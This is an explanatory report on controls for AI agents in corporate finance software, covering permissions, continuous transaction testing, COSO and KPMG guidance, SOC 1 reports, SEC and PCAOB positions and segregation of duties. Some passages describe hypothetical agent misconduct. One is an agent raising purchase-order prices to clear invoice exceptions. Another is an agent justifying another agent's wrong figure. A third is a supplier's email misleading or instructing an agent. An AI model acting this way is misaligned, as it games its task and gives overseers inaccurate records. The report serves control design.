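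Companies can also make mistakes during setup. Workday cannot copy these settings between environments, so a company that has tested an agent in a trial copy of its system must configure the agent again in the live one.

Even correct permissions only establish that a request came from an account entitled to make it. Someone who stole an agent's access token, a temporary credential accepted in place of a password, could replay requests until the token expired. Workday can't detect the theft, so the customer has to notice it and disable the agent's connection. This only slightly weakens the vendors' comparison, because a thief could exploit an employee's stolen session in the same way. The checks also don't catch any conflict of duties that the company has already built into a user's roles.

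Employees increasingly send requests from outside the suite. They can now make a request to Workday's Self-Service Agent from inside Microsoft's Copilot, but ERP Today reports that the transaction is still completed in Workday under the customer's existing approvals. Requests from other companies' agents must go through a Workday gateway, which applies the same security. SAP is opening its suite too, and said in May that other vendors' agents would be able to call on Joule agents from the fourth quarter of 2026. A purchase request might then pass from an employee to an outside agent to a Joule agent, and the log would need to record each step for an auditor to find out who made it.

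### Testing every transaction

Permissions and approvals decide whether a transaction can go ahead. Another argument for autonomy is that companies could drop some approvals if software checked every transaction afterwards, soon enough to stop any damage.

Companies require approval partly because they might otherwise find a mistake too late. Finance teams often review a sample of transactions or wait until the end of the month, when the money may already be gone. But an invoice due in 30 days leaves almost a month between entry and payment. If software checked every invoice in that time, a person might need to review only those it flagged.

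Workday is building a product to do this, the Financial Test Suite. In April 2026 CFO Dive reported that it would run in the background and look for duplicate invoices, potential fraud and other errors. Tim Wakeford, who runs product strategy for Workday's finance software, said companies could correct unusual transactions before closing the books or sending payments. "In an agentic world, the number of times you can test is almost infinite," he said. Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, describes the larger aim as "lights-out finance", in which agents continually do a wide range of manual tasks in the background.

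A supplier who resends invoice 1047 as 1047-A would get past Workday's existing check for repeated reference numbers. A broader test could flag the two invoices because they have the same amount, date and purchase order.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 10 are duplicates. A reviewer who reads 100 at random will find one duplicate every ten months on average. Now suppose software tests all 10,000, catches nine in ten duplicates and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good invoices:

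- duplicates caught: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- good invoices flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The staff would have to read about 109 invoices to find nine duplicates, which is far better than sampling. But if the agent stopped every flagged payment by itself, it would also hold up about 100 valid payments each month until someone released them. ERP Today's *Workday Advances ‘Lights-Out Finance’ Vision with Autonomous Financial Testing Tool* similarly argues that wrong flags become an operational risk because stopping a payment affects cash flow and relationships with suppliers.

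Workday has given different accounts of whether the agent would stop payments by itself. It told CFO Dive that when the software flags a duplicate invoice, "the agent takes action to stop that duplicate payment", which sounds as if the agent acts alone. *Get 450 Hours Back*, a later Workday post about its audit agent, says the testing tools will report exceptions and "recommend remediation". A recommendation would leave the decision with an accountant, who would have to act before the payment date.

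Workday is also releasing the product in stages. It announced the suite in autumn 2025, and Techzine listed the testing agent among those due in 2026. In April only a limited group of early customers had the suite, and Workday expected general availability in the second half of the year. By the end of July the Financial Audit Agent, which gathers evidence for auditors, was generally available, but Workday still described the ability to test all transactions as "upcoming". Workday's announcements also give no error rates for the tests, and a company would need those rates to decide how many approvals to remove.

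Buyers appear cautious. Wakeford told CFO Dive that finance chiefs were excited about agents but showed "a degree of professional skepticism". CFO Dive also cites a 2025 survey of 1,500 senior executives by the consultancy Capgemini, in which confidence in fully autonomous agents fell 16 percentage points in a year.

Even a very accurate test could replace only some approvals. An invoice for 20 chairs that nobody needs may match its order and receipt. The manager who approves the request decides whether to spend the money, and checking for errors can't replace that decision. The case for continuous testing is stronger later in the process, where an approver is mostly looking for mistakes.

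### What a company can undo

A company also has less reason to make a person approve every transaction first if it can easily undo mistakes. SAP says users can review, override and reverse anything an agent has done, and can always complete the task without AI. It also says it has ways to void or undo actions across its AI systems if something goes wrong.

Correcting errors afterwards works well for many accounting entries. If an agent posts a journal to the wrong account, an accountant can post the opposite entry, and the log will show both. Once the company has published its results, the accountant can still correct the ledger, but investors may already have traded shares based on the wrong figure.

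Payments are even harder to undo. If an agent pays an invoice twice, a user can reverse the second payment in the company's books, but the money will still be in the supplier's account. The company has to ask its bank to recall the payment or the supplier to return it. A regular supplier might take the amount off the next invoice, but a thief who had tricked the company into using a false bank account would have no reason to cooperate. SAP's promise covers actions its agents take in SAP's own systems, and it includes no explanation of how a customer would recover money from someone else's bank account.

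The same problem arises in HR. An employee can correct a wrong bank account before payday, but correcting it afterward won't recover a salary already paid. A recruiter can reopen a rejected application, but by then the company may have hired somebody else.

Whether a company can undo a transaction depends on what the software allows and how quickly someone notices the mistake. A payment run at the end of each week gives staff up to five working days to catch a bad invoice, while an instant payment gives them almost no time. A company could reasonably let an agent post a matched invoice on its own and still require a person to release the money. Oracle's invoice and payment agents already work roughly this way.

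The manual process is useful when an agent fails or the company turns it off, but it depends on having enough employees who remember how to do the work. A company that had cut its accounts payable team from ten people to two might struggle to process a month's invoices by hand, even if its software still worked.

### When the governance tools arrive

ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* raises an objection about timing. SAP planned to release four finance assistants in the second quarter of 2026, for closing the books, tax, billing and collecting money from customers. It planned to release the Governance Assistant in the fourth quarter, though that was the product most directly concerned with risk and compliance. A company could therefore have adopted the closing assistant in June and closed its second-quarter books in July, at least two months before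 the Governance Assistant was due.

The vendors' argument answers part of this well. The suite had permissions, approval chains and logs before it had any assistants. If a company requires an accountant to approve manual journals above $50,000, the closing assistant's journals should wait for that accountant even without the Governance Assistant.

SAP also had a separate governance product, AI Agent Hub, which it described as already generally available in its account of the May conference where it announced the assistants. Customers can use the hub to find, list and govern agents from SAP and other vendors, although SAP planned to add more features through the rest of 2026. A company adopting the closing assistant in June could therefore have had a list of its agents, as well as the suite's ordinary controls.

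It is less clear that the company would have had enough evidence for its auditors. ERP Today argues that each agent action must leave a record that controllers and auditors can use without reconstructing the decision. A list of agents and a record of approvals would provide some of that evidence, but they might not show why the closing assistant chose one estimate for December's electricity over another. The accountant who approved the journal might not know either.

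The vendors are adding controls designed for agents. In October, Workday agreed to buy C1.ai, a startup that manages what people and agents can access. Whiting reports that the technology will cover other companies' systems as well as Workday's. It will give an agent access when needed and remove it as soon as the agent's work or role ends, whereas an ordinary role usually stays with an account until someone changes it. Workday expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027, so for now its customers have to rely on the permissions they set up themselves and any controls in the other systems their agents use.

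## The case for separate controls on agents

Permissions and approval chains determine whether an agent may make an entry, but not whether the entry is correct. For employees' entries, companies rely on training and supervision, and a clerk who has learned an accounting rule will usually keep applying it. Audit firms and the bodies that write guidance on internal control argue that companies can't assume an agent will do the same, so they want controls that test the agent's work directly.

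Suppose a company spends $40,000 repairing a machine. Recording the repair as an expense lowers this year's profit by $40,000, while recording it as an improvement that will last ten years lowers it by about $4,000. An agent might choose the first treatment in March and the second for a nearly identical repair in April. It has permission to make both entries, and both look ordinary in the log. If the company requires approval only above $50,000, neither goes to a manager.

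COSO's guidance on generative AI advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence, because the model can be "confidently wrong". Its behaviour can also change when the company has changed nothing. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. A quarterly check showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. A company using an agent built into its software suite may not have that option, because the vendor usually decides which model the agent runs on.

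Agents also repeat mistakes quickly. A clerk who misreads a new invoice layout might get 50 invoices wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent might get 5,000 wrong overnight.

### The missing accrual

COSO's most useful case for finance teams is "The Vanishing Accrual". An accounting team used generative AI to accrue expenses automatically, based on past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and failed to record the accrual required that month.

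Suppose the supplier charged $30,000 a month. After the switch, its January invoice would not arrive until the end of March, so the accountants needed an accrual to record the cost in January. Without one, the company's January costs were $30,000 too low and its profit $30,000 too high.

No permission check could have caught this, because the suite applies its rules to requests and the software made none. An approval chain has the same weakness, since a manager can reject a journal only after someone submits it.

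The team found the omission during a routine month-end check of actual costs against expected costs. The close took longer, and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, had the controller (the head of accounting) review the accrual logic at every close, and set variance limits above which a person must investigate immediately.

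The case also gives the vendors some support, because an ordinary, non-AI control caught the mistake. But that control worked because it didn't depend on the software that made the error. Workday already sells an agent that looks for variances, and a company that used one agent to post accruals and another to review them would have less reason to expect the second to catch what the first had missed. COSO names no company and gives no amounts, so the case shows how this kind of error happens but not how often.

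### What COSO published

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body formed in 1985. It is funded by five associations, which represent accounting academics, certified public accountants, financial executives, management accountants and internal auditors. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and 17 principles. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the framework as the one companies most commonly use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting.

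COSO's AI guidance, released on 23 February 2026, applies those principles to generative AI, including agents. The guidance has less authority than the framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that it is neither a formally issued framework nor an update to the 2013 one, and that it does not contain a complete list of risks or controls. COSO warns that regulators may take a different view.

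COSO sorts AI by what it does instead of by product, using eight capability types. A company could use all eight in buying the 20 chairs:

| Capability type | Example in the chair purchase |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads the supplier's PDF invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Converts the supplier's product codes into the company's own |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches the invoice to the order and posts it |
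| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Finds that two chairs are missing, writes to the supplier and sends the case to a clerk |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimates the cost of chairs received but not yet billed |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Looks for duplicate invoices |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarises the returns policy in the supplier's contract |
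| Human–AI collaboration | Answers a clerk who asks why the invoice stopped |

One agent might do most of this work, so a company has to classify each action the agent takes. KPMG adds that the company should then look at the whole process, because information can get lost or altered between steps.

COSO and the software vendors SAP and Workday agree that existing controls such as segregation of duties are still necessary, but they disagree about whether those controls are enough. COSO fits its advice into its 2013 framework instead of creating a separate one. It also tells companies to consider whether they need generative AI at all, since a fixed rule is sometimes more reliable.

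### Controls on automatic posting

In COSO's example of automatic posting, an agent that reconciles accounts may post a match by itself only if its confidence score exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a record of the evidence. The company checks a sample of the entries posted after the change and keeps watching for shifts in the model's behaviour.

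Validation matters because a confidence score of 95 doesn't by itself show that 95 per cent of such matches are correct. Somebody has to check that by comparing the agent's output with known answers. COSO does not recommend a particular threshold or specify an acceptable error rate.

For transaction processing in general, COSO also wants companies to separate the people who configure the software from those who review its output, keep full audit trails for postings that nobody watched, and periodically redo some reconciliations by hand. They should track how often staff reverse or override the agent's entries. An increase in reversals after a vendor's update would be an early sign of a problem.

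Some configuration mistakes only cause delay. COSO describes one at a shared services centre, an office that does the accounting for several parts of a group. An incorrect currency conversion setup caused the software to flag many valid matches as exceptions, and the month-end close ran two days late. The centre now checks its exchange rates automatically each morning.

A threshold that is too low is more dangerous because the work appears to be going well. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automatic posting but doesn't describe how it happens. Suppose a company starts with a threshold of 95. At the end of a busy quarter the queue is long, so a manager lowers the threshold to 92, and two quarters later it is 88. Each change is small and makes the queue shorter. The agent now posts entries that a person would once have reviewed, although nobody decided to allow that much automation.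 Requiring several people to approve each change helps only if they compare the new threshold with the original as well as with last quarter's.

### Controls on longer tasks

When an agent carries out a multi-step task, much of the risk lies in where it sends the work. It might send a case to someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it or whose other duties conflict with it. COSO recommends that a named person oversee each such process, that companies simulate routing changes before using them, and that the screen show why a case went where it did. Companies should also record the expected route so they can detect departures from it.

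In COSO's example, an AI system assigned internal audit work to reviewers based on their expertise. The system had the wrong expertise tags, and a junior employee received a project to test controls. The company added a second check before the system could route high-risk or SOX-related work.

These measures work better for routing rules that people write than for choices an agent makes as it works. An agent can take a route that nobody simulated. The company can still compare that route with the expected one, but the agent may have finished by then. Even in COSO's own example of autonomous task execution, the agent gathers ledger data, runs reconciliations and assigns follow-up work, then compiles a package for a person to review.

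### When a company relies on an agent

COSO also offers a test for how much evidence a company needs. Management relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. COSO gives one example on each side of the line:

- **Reliance:** AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output.
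- **No reliance:** AI suggests the matches, but the employee responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review.

A person approves the entries in both examples, so a company that requires sign-off can still be in the first category. A manager who confirms an agent's proposed payments after reading only its summary is probably relying on the agent, even though the agent acts after approval.

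COSO expects a company that relies on AI to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company must document the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the configuration and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. This could be difficult with an agent built into a software suite. The customer may not know which model version the vendor was running on a given date, and Workday's data source for agents' inputs and outputs covers only 30 days.

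The second example is more lenient than it looks, because if an employee checks 50 matches out of 10,000, the company still depends on the AI for the other 9,950. Auditors also accept samples of human work, but a sample is most informative when the process stays the same. A model update halfway through the year could make the earlier results a poor guide to the later ones.

### KPMG's five risks

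KPMG identifies five new risks from agents in financial reporting. The first is that employees across a company create agents until nobody has a complete list of them or knows who is responsible for each. Registering agents, as Workday requires, partly addresses this, but a company may have agents in other systems.

The second is that an agent pursues its task at the expense of the purpose behind it. An agent told to clear invoice exceptions might raise the prices on purchase orders to match overcharges on the invoices. If it had permission to amend orders, this would not break any access rule.

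KPMG's third risk is that errors accumulate as agents pass work to one another. An agent may accept a wrong figure from another because checking it is not part of its task, or may even produce a justification for it. The fourth is that an error spreads through connected systems and becomes hard for staff to trace, especially if several agents share an account. SAP and Workday give their agents separate identities, which addresses the problem of shared accounts. The fifth is that a chain of agents combines duties that a company had deliberately separated.

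KPMG presents all five as potential risks and reports no incidents. Its proposed remedies include keeping a central inventory of agents, testing them on unusual cases, giving each agent only the access it needs, and stopping an agent automatically when its behaviour looks wrong. The suites can limit access, but a customer has to decide what counts as an unusual case in its own business.

### What a vendor's SOC 1 report leaves out

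A company that rents its accounting software can't test the controls in the vendor's data centre itself, so it normally relies on a SOC 1 report. In this report, an auditor examines the vendor's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. The company's own auditor can use the report as evidence.

KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover all the risks of agents. Such a report is organised around control objectives, meaning what the vendor's controls should achieve. If the objectives cover the ERP system as a whole, the auditor might have tested who can change the program without testing how reliably an agent chooses the account for an invoice. KPMG tells customers to ask whether the report has objectives specifically for agents. If it doesn't, they need to work out whether the broader ones cover the same risks.

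The vendor may also rely on another supplier. If a different company runs the language model an agent uses, and plays a significant part in the service, the customer should obtain that company's report as well.

SOC 1 reports also list complementary user entity controls, checks that the vendor assumes its customers carry out. A traditional example is removing an employee's access when they leave. KPMG expects that companies may depend more on these controls as vendors add AI, and that people will have to perform them. For an invoice agent, these controls could include reviewing a sample of its account choices and rechecking its accuracy after an update.

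Customers will have to do some of this work themselves, however thorough the vendor's report becomes. An auditor examining Oracle, for example, can test whether the Payables Agent applies a customer's settings properly, but has no reason to know whether a particular customer chose sensible settings.

Other kinds of report are weaker substitutes. A SOC 2 report covers areas such as security, privacy and processing integrity, and may support some of a customer's general IT controls. AI governance certificates can help a buyer assess a vendor, but KPMG says they generally don't address the specific risks to financial reporting. KPMG doesn't assess any particular vendor's report, so customers have to read the reports from their own vendors.

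### Who answers for an agent's posting

The vendor's role does not change who is responsible under Sarbanes-Oxley. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the accounts, whether a clerk, a fixed rule or an agent made the entries. According to a Chinese-language report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), SEC chief accountant Kurt Hohl said in a statement on 3 December 2026 that management remains responsible for accurate accounts and effective controls when it uses AI, and cannot transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor.

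A company might still recover money from a vendor under its contract, but the company's officers sign the certification, not the vendor. If the officers let agents post journals without finding out how anyone checked the results, not knowing about a particular error would be a weak excuse, because they are also responsible for the controls.

In practice, the officers depend on people below them. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it and the responsibility for its results. The controller, for example, might own an agent that posts accruals. If the IT department controls the agent's settings but the accounting team answers for its entries, no single owner has both the authority and the responsibility.

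The officers also need to know about fixes to agents. Suppose an agent posts several freight bills to the wrong account and the team rewrites the agent's instructions. According to KPMG's paper on the COSO guidance, when a control involves AI, a problem that leads to a design change may also indicate a control deficiency. The team therefore has to check whether the new instructions work and determine how large an error the old ones could have caused. Finance teams used to adjusting prompts after a poor answer may find this burdensome.

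The outside auditor has to decide how much of the agent's work to trust. EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026) reports that SEC staff told auditors to consider their clients' use of AI when assessing risk. Deloitte advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. Otherwise, a company could collect approval records for a year and then learn that the auditor wanted accuracy tests.

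Even with good evidence, the auditor may struggle to say whether the control works. A fixed rule that miscalculates has failed, but an agent that is right 99.5 per cent of the time may make fewer errors than the staff it replaced. COSO suggests that companies may increasingly judge AI by tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, explainability and how fast the model changes. Management must still reach a single conclusion under Section 404 about whether its controls are effective. An accuracy rate alone isn't enough for that conclusion, because 50 wrong postings of $20 matter far less than one of $5 million.

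### Where the SEC and the PCAOB stand

No SEC rule or PCAOB standard sets specific requirements for AI agents in financial reporting. The general rules on certification, record-keeping and internal control apply to agents as they do to any other way of making an entry.

The SEC has so far preferred reminders to new rules. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, said in June 2026 that the pace of change would make it hard to write anything "prescriptive or definitive", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. For now, companies would have to rely on existing frameworks such as COSO's and on the SEC's guidance for management on internal control. The chief accountant's office was considering reminders about risks such as invented answers and changes in a model's behaviour over time. Hohl's December statement appears to fit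 that plan. Its subtitle is "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The statement gives companies the SEC accounting staff's view of existing law, but it is not a rule. The chief accountant is the Commission's principal adviser on accounting and auditing, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025) explains, but the Commission has the authority to set standards. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has shown little interest in new AI rules for companies. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026) reports that Atkins and two other commissioners were sceptical of a proposal that companies disclose how they use AI and how their boards oversee it. Atkins argued that current rules already let companies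 tell investors about material risks.

The PCAOB is somewhat closer to publishing something about companies' use of AI. It announced a revised agenda on 30 September 2026, according to its *All Academics Updates*. The current agenda, in *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has five standard-setting projects, none specifically about AI. The projects on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business may consider technology. A separate research project looks at how companies and auditors use new tools, and could lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research.

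PCAOB staff also plan guidance for auditors on "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered the government in September to use in place of AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The guidance would cover auditors' own use of AI and how a company's use of AI in financial reporting affects the audit. The second part could help auditors decide what evidence to ask for when a client's agent posts journal entries. The PCAOB gives no publication date.

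Until then, auditors have to work from general standards. Writing for CalCPA, California's association of certified public accountants, Svetlana Gadzhieva explains that recent PCAOB amendments apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026. When auditors test a company's controls over electronic information, they must also test the relevant general IT controls, such as those over access and program changes. But the amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically.

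Gadzhieva also reports that PCAOB inspectors have criticised some audit firms for using AI to find unusual journal entries without recording how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. The inspectors counted this as a deficiency even if the AI had found the right entries. The findings don't cover clients' agents, but a company whose agent posts journals should probably expect its auditor to ask similar questions.

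### Cost and self-interest

Companies have good reasons to be wary of all this advice. The COSO guidance is voluntary, and the people promoting it often sell related work. One of its five authors is a managing director at EY, although COSO notes that the views are the author's own. Another used to lead AI work at a consulting firm. KPMG and Deloitte advise companies on controls, and Deloitte's summary of the guidance ends by promoting the firm's AI services. COSO's sponsors include associations whose members would do much of the extra checking.

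The software vendors also have an interest, since every additional control makes their agents look less attractive. Neither side has published the figures that would help a buyer most. COSO and KPMG give no error rates for agents in finance and don't estimate what the controls cost or how many misstatements they prevent. The vendors haven't shown that permissions and approvals keep errors to an acceptable level.

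Separate controls could be expensive. COSO lists 15 measures for automatic transaction processing and another 11 for autonomous task execution, and an agent that reconciles accounts and then follows up on discrepancies does both. In a company with one small accounts team, requiring several people to approve each threshold change might involve most of the team. Gadzhieva describes a similar problem in audits, where a PCAOB board member warned that inspectors might demand so much documentation that defending the use of AI would cost more than checking samples by hand.

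COSO calls its measures illustrative, says human checks should be proportionate to the risk, and warns against documentation so extensive that it cancels out the efficiency of AI. KPMG notes that a single control may cover several capabilities. A company could reasonably apply minimal controls to an agent that summarises contracts and extensive ones to an agent that posts revenue.

Many of the measures also duplicate what a well-run suite already has, including defined roles, exception queues and audit trails. The case is stronger for the things that permissions don't do: testing whether confidence scores reflect accuracy, recording which model and instructions produced an entry, checking the agent again after an update, and looking for entries that should exist but don't. The audit firms' commercial interest is a reason to question how much of this work a company needs to buy from them,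 since its own accountants could do much of it.

If the SEC adopts its proposal to limit auditor attestation, many companies will lose that outside check on their controls. At those companies, the managers who expect savings from agents would also decide how thoroughly to test them.

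## Whether duties stay separate when an agent does the work

SAP and Workday argue that existing permissions keep duties separate when an agent does the work, while KPMG warns that agents can combine duties a company had divided. Both can be right, because the usual test for segregation of duties checks what each account is allowed to do, and an agent can defeat the purpose of that separation without any account having too many permissions.

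### The standard conflict check

The test needs a list of pairs of permissions that nobody should hold together, such as creating a supplier and releasing a payment. Software then reports any account that holds both permissions in a pair. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) gives a formal version for roles, which are bundles of permissions. A constraint is a pair of roles {r, r′}, and a company satisfies it if no user has both. A more general form covers larger sets, so a company could require that creating a supplier, entering its invoice and paying it together involve at least three people.

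In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) describe static separation, in which no one who can initiate payments can also authorise them, and warn that it may be too rigid for a business. Under dynamic separation, the same person may do both, but may never authorise a payment they initiated. To enforce the dynamic rule, the software has to compare the user IDs on each payment as well as check roles.

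An agent that is limited to one user's permissions cannot create a new static conflict. In delegate mode, Workday allows only what falls within both the user's permissions and the agent's skills. If P(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds, and S is the set that the agent's skills can use, then

P(agent acting for u) = P(u) ∩ S ⊆ P(u)

An agent acting for user u can hold only permissions in P(u), the set of permissions u holds. If the agent held both permissions in a forbidden pair, u would hold both too and would fail the separation-of-duties check even without an agent. So if u passes the check, the agent also passes, regardless of how well it reasons.

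The proof covers one user at a time, though. The check also assumes that the company has listed the right pairs and that two accounts mean two separate judgements.

### One agent for the clerk and the manager

Suppose a supplier bills for 20 chairs, the receipt shows 18, and the supplier has sent an email about "your completed order". A clerk asks an agent to deal with the mismatch. The agent takes the email as proof that all 20 chairs arrived and prepares an override request. A manager then asks the same agent to summarise the request and draft a reply. The agent finds the same email, makes the same mistake and drafts an approval, which the manager submits.

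| Identity | Can request an override | Can approve an override | Static conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Agent acting for the clerk | Yes | No | No |
| Agent acting for the manager | No | Yes | No |

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, note that tasks running on the same model can have different identities and permissions. A conflict check compares only the identities, so one misreading by the model can produce both a request and the reason to approve it without anyone breaking a rule.

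A dynamic check could give either answer, because Workday's log names both the agent and the employee it acted for. If the software compared the employees, it would find a clerk and a manager and allow the override. If it compared the agents, it would find the same agent twice and raise an alarm, even if the manager had counted the chairs in the warehouse.

### Permissions that build up

The proof doesn't cover ambient mode, where no user's permissions limit the agent. Suppose a company gives an ambient agent a skill for creating personnel records when people are hired. Six months later the payroll team adds a skill for entering bank details, and then one for approving timesheets. Each addition saves some work and looks harmless, but the three skills together would let the agent put a nonexistent employee on the payroll and pay them.

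The standard check would catch this if reviewers ran it on everything the agent can do, but it fails when they look only at the skill they are adding. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes this growth in permissions as quiet and incremental, and says teams rarely review it. Permissions can also build up across systems that each look low-risk alone. Bots caused similar problems. The consultancy Protiviti found that companies frequently merged several activities into one automated process to save time, and only later discovered that they had created a conflict.

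Workday gives an agent separate accounts for its ambient and delegate modes. The ambient account might be able to create suppliers while the delegate account, acting for someone in treasury, can release payments. Each account would pass the check, but the same agent could do both jobs once the treasury employee asked for a payment. Workday's report on the security policies behind an agent's skills opens from an individual skill, so a reviewer may have to work out the agent's combined access by hand.

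### A chain across four systems

The best-developed example of a conflict between systems comes from the accounting firm PwC. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company that uses agents from four vendors to handle its sales. A Salesforce agent finds customers and writes quotes. When a deal closes, an Oracle agent records the revenue, an SAP agent buys any outside services needed to deliver the work, and a Workday agent updates the salesperson's commission.

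Each agent had suitable permissions in its own system and passed every access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the profit left after paying for outside services. On a $100,000 deal with $85,000 of outside services, for example, an $18,000 commission would turn a $15,000 profit into a $3,000 loss. The company found the problem only because someone analysed the margins by hand.

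Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company or say whether the case is real, and PwC sells advice on such problems. They present the case as a failure of segregation of duties, but the term fits loosely, since no agent approved its own work or hid anything. Four departments of people following the same commission plan could have lost the same money, and the company could have prevented the loss by holding back commissions until all the costs were known. The main difference is that a human buyer ordering $85,000 of services for a $100,000 deal might have asked the salesperson about it.

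The gap between systems also existed before agents. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* points out that a person with no conflict in any one system may still influence several stages of a process. *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (2008) criticised earlier formal models for covering only users, roles, sessions and permissions, and leaving out other parts of the business.

A clearer conflict would arise if one coordinating agent told an SAP agent to add a supplier and an Oracle agent to pay it. SAP would record a permitted change to the supplier list, and Oracle would record a permitted payment. The coordinating agent might need no permission in either system beyond the ability to send requests to the other two agents, and few companies are likely to include that permission in their list of conflicts.

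### Setting an agent's limits and reviewing its work

Suppose an accounts payable manager sets the limit below which an agent may post invoices alone, and also chooses which of those invoices to review each month. The manager raises the limit from $1,000 to $5,000. A friend's company then sends several invoices for $4,800, and the manager chooses not to review them. The manager never enters, approves or pays an invoice, so a list of conflicting duties written before the company had agents would not include this conflict.

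The company can fix this by adding a pair to the list: configuring an agent and reviewing its output. COSO recommends keeping these jobs apart. Under Workday's set-up instructions, however, the administrator gives one security group access to both the agents' settings and the reports on their activity, including the audit trail. The permissions are separate, so a company could presumably depart from the instructions and divide them between two groups. Being able to read the audit trail doesn't mean being able to change it, but the people best placed to notice a bad setting might still be the ones who chose it.

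Companies already face a version of this problem with ordinary software. In a paper on IT controls, KPMG links some material weaknesses to companies that let the same people write and deploy changes to a system. *Control 2.8*, part of an open framework for governing agents at financial firms, similarly requires that no one person can initiate, approve and deploy an agent.

Someone can also change what an agent does by changing what it reads. If a policy document tells the agent that a certain supplier's invoices don't need a receipt, the document works much like a setting. *ContextNest* (2026) proposes a system for managing such documents. In its stricter mode, nobody can approve a version they wrote, not even senior reviewers. The server enforces this rule, so users can't get around it by tampering with the software on their own computers.

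### Whether two agents count as two checkers

A company could have one agent prepare a transaction and another approve it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, divides 11 agents among six departments. The agents that approve requests can only read documents, so they can't carry out the transactions they approve. Each agent has its own memory and its own credentials for each system.

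These measures reproduce the usual separation of duties between employees. But agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes. KPMG argues that people's different perspectives act as a natural check, while a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once.

Suppose each of two agents misreads a share p of invoices, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always misread the same invoices. The share that both misread is

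p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each agent misreads 5 per cent of 10,000 invoices, the number that both misread is:

- 25 if ρ = 0
- about 260 if ρ = 0.5
- 500 if ρ = 1

In the last case the second agent adds nothing. KPMG provides no data on where real agents fall in this range. The mistakes of two agents on one model might have a fairly low correlation if the agents have different instructions and look at different documents. Mistakes by two clerks trained by the same supervisor aren't entirely independent either.

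One reply is that independence matters less for agents, because companies separate duties mainly to stop people from stealing and covering it up. Ferraiolo and Kuhn say the rule is valuable because it deters fraud. An agent has no debts and no bank account, and gains nothing by helping another agent hide a false invoice.

There is some evidence that taking people out of the process strengthens financial controls. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, searched the filings of US listed companies for disclosures that they had automated part of their financial reporting. These companies had 61.8 per cent lower odds of a material weakness, and the improvement appeared in the areas of accounting they had automated. Ashraf's explanation is that people cause many control failures through forgetfulness, error, collusion and fraud. But the study's examples come from filings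 for 2011 to 2017 and involve products such as billing and purchase approval software, which are far more predictable than an agent.

Ashraf also found that audit fees and the number of audit committee meetings rose in the first years after a company automated, then fell, which suggests that people had stopped watching as closely. In those later years, investors reacted more negatively when a company did disclose a weakness.

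The argument from motive is right that two agents are unlikely to conspire for money, but it doesn't deal with honest mistakes, which a second checker is also supposed to catch. It also overlooks the people around the agent, who still have motives. A dishonest clerk who needs a colleague's approval has to find one who will go along with the fraud and keep quiet. If one agent effectively does both jobs, the clerk only has to mislead the agent. A supplier could try the same thing by putting a persuasive false statement in an invoice or email. Zhou and Zhang stress that information an agent reads may inform its decisions but should not give it more authority. That rule protects against an email that tells the agent to approve a payment, but not against one that lies about how many chairs arrived.

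An agent can also appear to conceal an error without self-interest, for example by justifying another agent's wrong figure to finish its own task.

### Checking the whole transaction

For an ambient agent, a company can combine the agent's permissions across all its skills, accounts and systems, then run the standard separation-of-duties check. This takes little effort and would catch permissions that have built up. It works badly for a general-purpose agent in delegate mode. An agent that serves the whole finance department can act for both clerks and managers, so its combined permissions would include almost every forbidden pair.

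For these agents, it makes more sense to check which people and agents worked on each transaction. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend evaluating duties over the full chain, using shared identifiers and a central log so that an auditor can follow a transaction from one system to the next. They would also put the software that coordinates agents under the same controls as any other important financial system.

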